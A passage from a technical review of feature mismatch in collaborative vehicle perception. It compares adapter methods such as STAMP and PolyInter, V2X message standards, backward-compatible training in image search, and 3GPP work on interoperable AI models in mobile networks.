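The four feature-based methods work very differently, but their results for the two lidars are within two points of one another. For the camera collaborator, they are more than 11 points apart. Converting features between two lidar encoders seems to be a fairly easy problem that many designs can solve. A camera network has to infer distances that a lidar measures, so its features differ from a lidar's in content as well as form.

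HEAL (2024) keeps one fusion network and detection head fixed, and each new agent retrains its encoder until its features work with them. The new agent needs the fixed network's weights but no recordings from anyone else. Wang and colleagues object that a company would have to either keep an additional encoder for collaboration or change the one its cars rely on when driving alone. HEAL's good score is also weak evidence about the original mismatch, because the retrained encoder produces new features and the score doesn't show what the old ones contained.

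Xia and colleagues give the ego agent a single translator, PolyInter, and one prompt per type of collaborator. Each prompt is a learned map of numbers that the translator adds to the incoming features. When a new type appears, the ego agent's company trains only a new prompt and a small resizing layer. Compressed prompts for a collaborator using the SECOND encoder had about 160,000 trainable numbers, 1.4% of the translator's total, and still gave better results than MPDA or PnPDA.

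PolyInter's AP@0.7 was 73.0 with CoBEVT as the fusion module and a new SECOND encoder as the collaborator, compared with 71.6 for MPDA and 64.6 for PnPDA. However, PolyInter's shared translator had already been trained with another SECOND variant. When it had been trained only with PointPillars and VoxelNet encoders, the score was 69.7, below MPDA's. A shared translator is thus most useful for new encoders that resemble those it was trained with. All the models in this experiment used the same training data.

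In *STAMP*, all agents agree on a reference network. Each agent trains an adapter that converts its features into that network's feature space, and a reverter that converts features from that space back into its own. Thirty encoders would then need 60 small modules, instead of the 870 needed to convert directly between every pair in both directions. Adding an agent took about 1 megabyte of storage and 2.4 hours of training on one graphics processor, compared with 17.1 hours for earlier methods.

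Xia and colleagues argue that two conversions in a row lose more information than one. But Wang and colleagues' comparison shows no sign of a serious loss, since STAMP scored slightly higher than HEAL, which doesn't convert. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception via Generative Communication Mechanism*, consider it unrealistic to expect competing carmakers to agree on a reference network.

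STAMP also tolerated position errors much better than sharing boxes did. With four agents and typical position errors of 0.4 metres, its AP@0.5 on OPV2V was 90.9. Detection fusion scored 61.7 and recalibrated detection fusion 62.8, both far below the 87.4 of the ego agent alone. This is a good reason to convert features even though boxes would be simpler to exchange.

GT-Space builds its common space from labels instead of from any company's network. For each labelled object, a small network encodes the position, size, heading and class, and writes the result into the cells that the object covers. Each agent trains one adapter to convert its own feature map into this space. A common fusion network and detection head then combine the converted maps and detect objects, so every vehicle must carry both alongside its own. Because the target contains only labelled objects, the adapter may be doing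 part of the detection. GT-Space's success is therefore weaker evidence than PLDA's that a simple conversion can fix the mismatch.

*Linking Modality Isolation in Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Chao and Chen, 2026) gives each type of agent a codebook, a numbered list of typical feature vectors. An agent translates its features into the receiver's codes and sends one number per cell, which cut message size by a factor of 1,024. Average precision (AP), measured with a required overlap of 0.3 between predicted and true boxes, was up to 4.6% higher than that of earlier methods on OPV2V and up to 12.1% higher on DAIR-V2X. The agents differed in sensor or model, and the method addresses a setting where they also never appear together in a training scene, so the result can't separate the effects of these factors.

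GenComm, a system by Zhou and colleagues, replaces the collaborator's features. The collaborator sends a compressed map of where it sees something, and the ego agent generates matching features in its own form with a diffusion model, a network that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Zhou and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on two sets of simulated and real driving data and a third that includes roadside units. They also report at least 81% less computation for each added agent than the leading adapter-based method. Here too, the agents differed in sensors and models, and training data was not the variable tested. ALF, which starts from boxes, avoids foreign features in a similar way. The success of these methods doesn't show that the original features could be converted, because the ego agent never reads them.

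### How simple is the conversion?

If separate training mostly reorders, rescales and mixes channels, one fixed matrix applied to every cell should repair most of the damage. STAMP provides some support for this. Accuracy changed little when the usual adapter was replaced with a single layer that only mixes the channels within each cell, or with three attention layers. A channel-mixing layer needs just 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for maps with 64 channels.

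In PolyInter, removing the part that matches channels lowered AP@0.7 by 11.7 points for a VoxelNet collaborator and 5.9 for a PointPillars one, but only 0.5 for SECOND. Removing the part that compares different places on the map lowered it by 5 to 10 points for all three. These encoders use different cell sizes, so information about one car may be spread over the cells differently, and a matrix applied to each cell separately can't correct that.

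The obvious experiment would be to convert features between Lu and colleagues' two PointPillars encoders trained on the same data, first by reordering them, then by reordering and rescaling them, then with a full matrix, and finally with PLDA. If the full matrix recovered all the lost performance, the mismatch would be a change of basis. Any further gain from PLDA would point to differences that a fixed conversion can't express.

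An adapter can also convert features successfully without improving the ego agent's detections. In one of STAMP's tests, a lidar agent working alone scored 94.1 at AP@0.5, compared with 90.9 when it used unconverted features from other agents and 93.6 when it used converted ones. A camera agent in the same group rose from 39.9 to 76.0. STAMP attributes the lidar agent's small loss to the camera agent's poor detections, which feature conversion can't correct.

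The receiver's network can also limit how much a repair helps. Wang and colleagues found that PnPDA and STAMP helped camera agents less than GT-Space did, and they suspect that precise positions from a lidar are lost when lidar features are converted into a camera network's features. Those features may be unable to represent the positions as precisely.

### Pairs of maps, weights and labels

Every adapter needs something from both sides. PLDA needs the two encoders to process the same scenes, which is easy if both companies use similar lidars but harder if one company's encoder needs camera images that the public dataset lacks, or a lidar with a different arrangement of beams. FDA, MPDA and GT-Space also need labelled scenes. HEAL doesn't need shared recordings, but it requires access to the fixed network's weights.

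Liu and colleagues call the extreme case modality isolation, where two types of agent never appear in the same training scene. They point out that most alignment methods cannot be trained on such data because they need two views of the same place. Private fleets that record in different cities would have this problem unless their owners agreed to drive together or use public data.

Adapters have usually trained with the encoders of their "unknown" collaborators, or with similar ones. Lu and colleagues describe PLDA's collaborators as completely unknown, meaning that the ego agent's company doesn't have their weights or training data. The adapter still trains on feature maps from the particular encoder it will be used with. MPDA was tested with encoders that were new to it, but it had trained with closely related ones.

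PolyInter shows how far accuracy may fall without such preparation. When Xia and colleagues removed each collaborator's own prompt, AP@0.7 fell from 65.8 to 7.8 for the PointPillars collaborator, from 66.3 to 16.8 for SECOND and from 55.1 to 2.3 for VoxelNet. An ego agent that receives features from an encoder for the first time would do far better requesting bounding boxes than running the features through a translator made for other encoders.

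### Adapters that go out of date

An adapter is fitted to two particular sets of weights, so an update to either encoder can make it wrong. Suppose A has an adapter that swaps the two numbers sent by its twin. The twin's maker then trains a new release from scratch, and its features happen to be in the same order as A's. The new encoder sends (3, 1) for a pedestrian hidden from A, the adapter turns this into (1, 3), and A's output is −1. A could have used the new features directly, so the adapter now causes the failure.

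This failure is as silent as the original mismatch, and the ego agent's company may not even know that there has been an update.

A smaller change would be harder to notice. If the new release is fine-tuned from the old one, its channels probably keep their order, and the old adapter will still work for most objects. But suppose the response to pedestrians becomes 30% weaker, so that the encoder sends (0.7, 2.1) instead of (1, 3). After the swap, A's output is 3.5, below the threshold of 4, and the pedestrian disappears from the results while nearby cars remain.

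Lu and colleagues expect companies to update their detectors often, and their solution is to train a new adapter for each version. That would work, but none of these repair studies measures how much accuracy an old adapter loses after an update, or how quickly. A simple test would be to train an adapter for one checkpoint of an encoder, then use it unchanged with later checkpoints and with an encoder from a new training run.

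The number of adapters to replace after an encoder update depends on the design. With 30 encoders and a separate adapter for each direction between each pair, one update puts 58 adapters out of date: 29 that convert from the updated encoder and 29 that convert into it. In STAMP, the company that made the update replaces its own two modules, and nobody else has to change anything. A change to the common space would affect everyone.

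Training adapters takes little compute, so the harder part is making sure each vehicle uses the right one. During a software rollout, cars with the old and new releases share the road for weeks, and the ego agent needs an adapter for each release. If each message included a fingerprint of the sender's weights, the ego agent could look up the matching adapter, or request bounding boxes if it had no match.

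## Evidence from deployed systems and standards

A vehicle can look up the right adapter only if collaborators send it feature maps and identify the encoders that made them. The European message standard for shared perception provides for neither; like its American counterpart, it describes detected objects. The failures measured in the laboratory have therefore had little chance to occur on public roads. Engineers have more practical experience with separately trained encoders in image search and mobile networks, although neither is a close match for perception.

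### What the road messages contain

The European standard, *Collective Perception Service* (2023) from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines a message that a vehicle or roadside unit uses to report what its sensors have detected.

| Part of the message | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | Version of the message format, message type, sender's temporary ID |
| Management | Reference time and position |
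| Sender | A vehicle's orientation and trailers, or a roadside unit's link to a road map |
| Sensors | Type of each sensor and the region it covers |
| Perception regions | Places where coverage is better or worse than the sensor description implies |
| Perceived objects | Position of each object, with optional speed, size, class, age and quality |

A receiver can understand "pedestrian, 14 metres north and 3 metres east" without knowing anything about the sender's network. The clauses that define these parts of the message have no entry for a feature map or for the network or software release that detected the objects. The version number in the header refers to the message format. The format leaves room for new parts, so a later edition could add these entries.

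The message also makes a missing object easier to interpret than a feature map does. A receiver can use the sensor's position and the reported objects to work out which areas were hidden from the sender. For the pedestrian behind the van, the receiver could distinguish a collaborator that had a clear view and found nobody from one whose view was also blocked, which it could not do with a mismatched feature map.

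In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (J3224, 2022) sets out information elements "to describe detected objects". China is developing a similar message, according to *Intersection Safety via Infrastructure Sensor-Sharing* (2024), a report from 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies. The report recommends profiles for using the three regional messages to share objects detected by roadside sensors. SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) is broader and classifies applications by the type and accuracy of the data they need, but it is an information report and doesn't set a message format.

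Even the standards for object messages are still maturing. Neumann (2024), in *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers*, wrote that industry did not yet consider the 2023 European edition ready for production and that a revision was under way. The report concerns compilers whose encodings of the message were incompatible at the bit level. Engineers can fix that kind of fault by checking each compiler's output against the published encoding rules, but no such rules exist for the 256 channels of a feature map.

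### A common format for a private score

Standard messages remove feature mismatch but not the disagreement over confidence scores that weakened detection fusion. The European standard gives each object an optional quality grade from 0 to 15, based on how long the sender has tracked the object, how confident its detector is, and how consistently it has found the object. ETSI lets each system decide how to assess confidence and detection success.

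The sender first smooths the detector's confidence over time, so that recent values count for more. It multiplies the result by 15 and rounds down to get a rating r_c. It does the same with a series of ones and zeros for successful and failed detections to get r_d. A third rating, r_a, rises by one for every 100 milliseconds of tracking, up to 15. The grade is a weighted average, again rounded down:

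quality = ⌊ (w_d r_d + w_c r_c + w_a r_a) / (w_d + w_c + w_a) ⌋

Suppose two cars have each tracked the same pedestrian for half a second without a gap, and the three weights are equal. One detector gives a steady confidence of 0.9, so its ratings are 15, 13 and 5 and the grade is 11. The other gives 0.6, so its ratings are 15, 9 and 5 and the grade is 9. Both cars use the same formula, but the grades differ because their networks assign different confidences. The grade does not show which detector is better calibrated. Recalibration, as in the detection-fusion experiments, would address this without changing the message.

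### Trials on the road

The best-documented trial closely resembles the scene with the van. *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages*, published by the US Federal Highway Administration in 2026, describes a demonstration at a transport congress in Atlanta in 2025. A pedestrian crossed in front of an emergency vehicle, out of sight of an automated car approaching from behind. A roadside camera detected the pedestrian, a roadside unit broadcast the detection in a J3224 message, and the car yielded. More than 500 people rode along during the event.

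In simulations with delivery trucks hiding the pedestrian, sharing detections cut collisions by up to 98% in a few chosen scenes, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. The trial shows that agents can solve the hidden-pedestrian problem without interpreting one another's features, provided that one of them detects the pedestrian on its own. Traffic Technology Today reports a similar broadcast at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, where video and lidar sensors located pedestrians and cyclists and the system sent their positions in J3224 messages.

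Neither trial could expose feature mismatch. FHWA plans further tests with delays, lost messages and sensor errors, but these wouldn't expose it either unless the vehicles also exchanged features.

The studies that measured mismatch, by Li, Lu, Xu, Song and their colleagues, used simulated scenes or recordings that the researchers processed afterwards. They document no live exchange of features between separately built vehicles, and no crash or near miss caused by a mismatch. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence about safety, because crashes don't usually come to light in research papers and a mismatch is hard to trace after a crash. A carmaker could also exchange features within its own fleet in a private format that the public standards would not require or show. If all its cars ran the same release, they would avoid mismatch until the next update.

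Feature sharing would also have to fit the privacy rules of the existing messages. Vehicles that use pseudonyms change their ID periodically to make them harder to track. After a change, the sender must give its detected objects new IDs and report them as newly detected. An ego agent that had tested a collaborator's features and stored the result, as in HyDRA, would then not recognize the car and would have to test it again. A fingerprint of the encoder's weights would avoid the second test. However, it could make a car easy to track if only three prototypes ran the same encoder release, though it would reveal little if 100,000 cars did.

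### Stored features in image search

Companies that run image search or face recognition encounter a version of this problem within their own systems. They encode each picture once and store the resulting list of features. To answer a query, the system encodes the new picture and looks for the most similar stored list. If engineers replace the encoder, the features of new queries may no longer match the stored ones.

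Suppose the old encoder stored (3, 1) for one person and (1, 2) for another. A retrained encoder with its channels swapped encodes a new photograph of the first person as (1, 3). The cosine similarity of (1, 3) is 0.6 to that person's stored features and 0.99 to the other person's. The system returns the wrong person with a very high score, and, as on the road, every output is well formed.

The direct solution is to encode the whole collection again, which engineers call backfilling. Backfilling a billion photographs at a thousand per second would take about 12 days, and it is impossible if the company has deleted the originals.

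Yantao Shen and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2020, called backward-compatible training. They train the new encoder with two goals:

loss = L(new features, new classifier) + λ L(new features, old classifier)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is the loss from running the new encoder's features through the old network's classifier, whose weights stay frozen. λ sets how much the second term counts. In the two-feature example, the old classifier's weights are (2, −1), so the features (1, 3) would give −1 where the correct answer needs at least 4. The second term penalises that result and pushes training towards features such as (3, 1).

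Their test of success compares two searches of the old store:

accuracy(new queries, old store) > accuracy(old queries, old store)

If this holds, the company benefits from the new encoder immediately and can backfill later or not at all. Shen and colleagues reported that encoders trained this way were compatible in face recognition, including between networks with different architectures.

This approach suits a single carmaker's software updates. The company owns the old fusion module and detection head, so it can freeze them and train the next encoder to produce features they can use. Older cars could then read features from newer ones without an update. The new cars must also read features from the old encoder, which the company could handle separately by including those features when it trains the new fusion module.

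The comparison does not hold between competitors, because the second term of the loss requires the other company's classifier, or in a car, its fusion module and detection head. HEAL, which also trains encoders to suit a fixed network, has the same requirement.

The tasks also differ, because image search, like the stitched classifiers, treats each picture as a whole. Compatibility good enough to find the right face might therefore still leave too much error to find a pedestrian. An image-search company can also fix a bad update by re-encoding its pictures, whereas a moving car has to act on a feature map within a fraction of a second.

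### Phones and base stations from different makers

Mobile networks are closer to the case of two competing carmakers. A base station with several antennas can aim its signal at a phone if it knows how the signal from each antenna arrives there. The phone measures this and reports it back. A neural encoder on the phone could compress the report, and a decoder at the base station could reconstruct it. The phone's maker and the network supplier are usually different companies, and neither wants to disclose its neural network.

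3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, has worked on this problem since its Release 18 studies. *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang et al., 2025) describes the options 3GPP considered. In Type 1, one party trains both halves of the model. In Type 2, each party trains its own half in a joint process, for instance by exchanging gradients, the values used to adjust each network's weights. In Type 3, the parties train separately. Later studies concentrated on Type 3, and 3GPP gave Type 2 low priority.

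"Separate" has a narrower meaning here than in the perception experiments, because the two halves are never trained completely independently. In one approach that 3GPP judged feasible, the standard would include a reference encoder, decoder or both, and each company would train its own half against the fixed reference for the other. In another, one side would give the other either sample channel measurements with the matching compressed messages, or its encoder's weights with sample measurements. *Contrastive Predictive Coding with Compression for Enhanced Channel State Feedback* (2026) counts only a handful of recent studies of Type 3 training, so the evidence is still limited.

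Nokia and Qualcomm built a prototype that shows how this can work without exchanging weights. Korpi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning*, trained its two halves in sequence:

1. Qualcomm, as the phone's maker, trained an encoder together with a temporary decoder.
2. It ran channel data through the encoder and gave Nokia the results, paired with the original data. The method calls for hundreds of thousands of such pairs.
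3. Nokia trained its own decoder to reconstruct the original data from the compressed version.

The encoder reduced each report from 71,680 bits to 2,560, and the phone sent one every 10 milliseconds. Each report also carried an encoder ID that the base station used for decoding. The European road message lacks this kind of label.

Korpi and colleagues also trained a single decoder to work with several encoders by adding an index to its input that identifies the encoder. They report accuracy comparable to that of a dedicated decoder for each encoder, and the prototype outperformed a method without machine learning. Every decoder in the comparison had trained on output from the encoder it served, so the results don't show how much accuracy a decoder would lose with an encoder it hadn't trained with.

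The exchange of paired data resembles the training of PLDA, and the prototype likewise shows that companies can make learned features readable without revealing their networks. The 3GPP work weakens the objection by Zhou and colleagues that agreement on a common feature space is unrealistic, because competing mobile companies have settled on standardised reference models as a feasible direction. However, they had a narrower task and a standards body that already governed the link. The current 3GPP work on pairing models, monitoring them and falling back to older methods began in June 2025 and runs until 2027.

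### Checking against the right answer

A base station has an advantage over a car, because the network can send a known reference signal and measure the true channel. Engineers can then score the reconstruction with the squared generalised cosine similarity:

score = |ŵᴴw|² / (‖ŵ‖² ‖w‖²)

Here w lists the correct antenna settings, ŵ lists the reconstructed ones, and ᴴ is the conjugate transpose, so ŵᴴw is an ordinary dot product for real numbers. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. If the correct settings were (3, 1) and a mismatched decoder returned (1, 3), the score would be 36/100, or 0.36. An ego vehicle has no equivalent measurement for a pedestrian it can't see.

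Even with this advantage, a monitor can miss a problem. Huang and colleagues simulated a move between two types of city environment and trained a compression model for each. After the move, the score was about 10% higher with the new environment's model than with the old one. But the score could rise even with the old model, because the new environment was simpler, so an engineer who watched only for a drop would have seen nothing wrong. V2VAM's partial loss after the encoder swap was easy to overlook for a similar reason.

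The 10% loss is the only one measured here, and it came from a change of environment, not from pairing two companies' models. It is closer to the effect of different training data when the encoder and decoder already match. The loss is small compared with those seen when researchers swapped encoders without an adapter, but the tasks and scores differ too much for a direct comparison.

The consequences also differ. A bad reconstruction makes the base station aim its signal poorly, which lowers the phone's data rate, but the network can return to a conventional report. The base station also decodes each report separately, whereas an ego agent mixes received features with its own and can lose detections it had already made.

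### Ninety pairs from ten versions

A fleet with ten encoder versions has 10 × 9 = 90 sender-receiver combinations, counted the same way as the 870 for 30 encoders. An eleventh version adds 20. If the oldest version leaves service at the same time, the total stays at 90, but 18 of the combinations are new.

The other two fields have an easier task:

| Setting | What has to work together | Pairs with ten versions | Added by one more |
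|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fusion between vehicles | Every version with every other, in both directions | 90 | 20 |
| Image search | Each version's queries with the stores of all older versions | 45 | 10 |
| Mobile networks, ten encoders and ten decoders | Every decoder with every encoder | 100 | 10 for a new encoder |

The number of pairings grows fastest for vehicles because each one both sends and receives. Converting features doesn't necessarily prevent this growth. In Zhou and colleagues' GenComm system, each agent fine-tunes a message extractor for the receiver's model, because different networks assign different confidence to the same location. Although each extractor is small, ten mutually incompatible versions could need 90 of them, one for each pairing of sender and receiver.

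Pair tests also leave out scenes with several collaborators. Suppose network A represents a car as (3, 1) and two slightly mismatched collaborators each send (2.4, 1.6). If A averages its own features with those of one collaborator, the result is (2.7, 1.3). A's weights of (2, −1) then give an output of 4.1, just above the threshold of 4. With both collaborators, the average is (2.6, 1.4) and the output is 3.8, so A misses the car even though each pair would have passed its test. Ten versions allow 10 × 36 = 360 combinations of one receiver and two collaborators in which all three versions differ.

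A carmaker could reduce the number of combinations that need repair by fine-tuning each release from the last and adding backward-compatible training.

### Where risk reports place the problem

Broader work on AI safety has paid more attention to what agents do than to whether they can read one another's features. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination means agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal. The report includes a case study called "Zero-Shot Coordination Failures in Driving", where "zero-shot" means the agents have had no practice together.

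That case concerns behaviour. Two cars that meet at a narrow gap might each have learned to wait for the other, and both could stand still while seeing each other perfectly. Feature mismatch can occur between cars that follow the same driving rules. It counts as miscoordination because the agents share a goal and fail to achieve it together, but practising driving manoeuvres wouldn't correct it. In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge risks that stem from agents' general incompetence or vulnerabilities rather than from their objectives. That category better describes an encoder whose output another network can't use.

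They criticize developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. A carmaker does this when it tests its encoder only with its own detection head.

Installing the same encoder in every manufacturer's cars would be the simplest way to eliminate feature mismatch, but all the cars would then share that encoder's blind spots. In their taxonomy, Hammond and colleagues list this kind of uniformity, and the correlated failures it can cause, among the risks of connected agents. If the common encoder had never learned to recognise an electric scooter, a second car with a clear view of one could not help the first car detect it.
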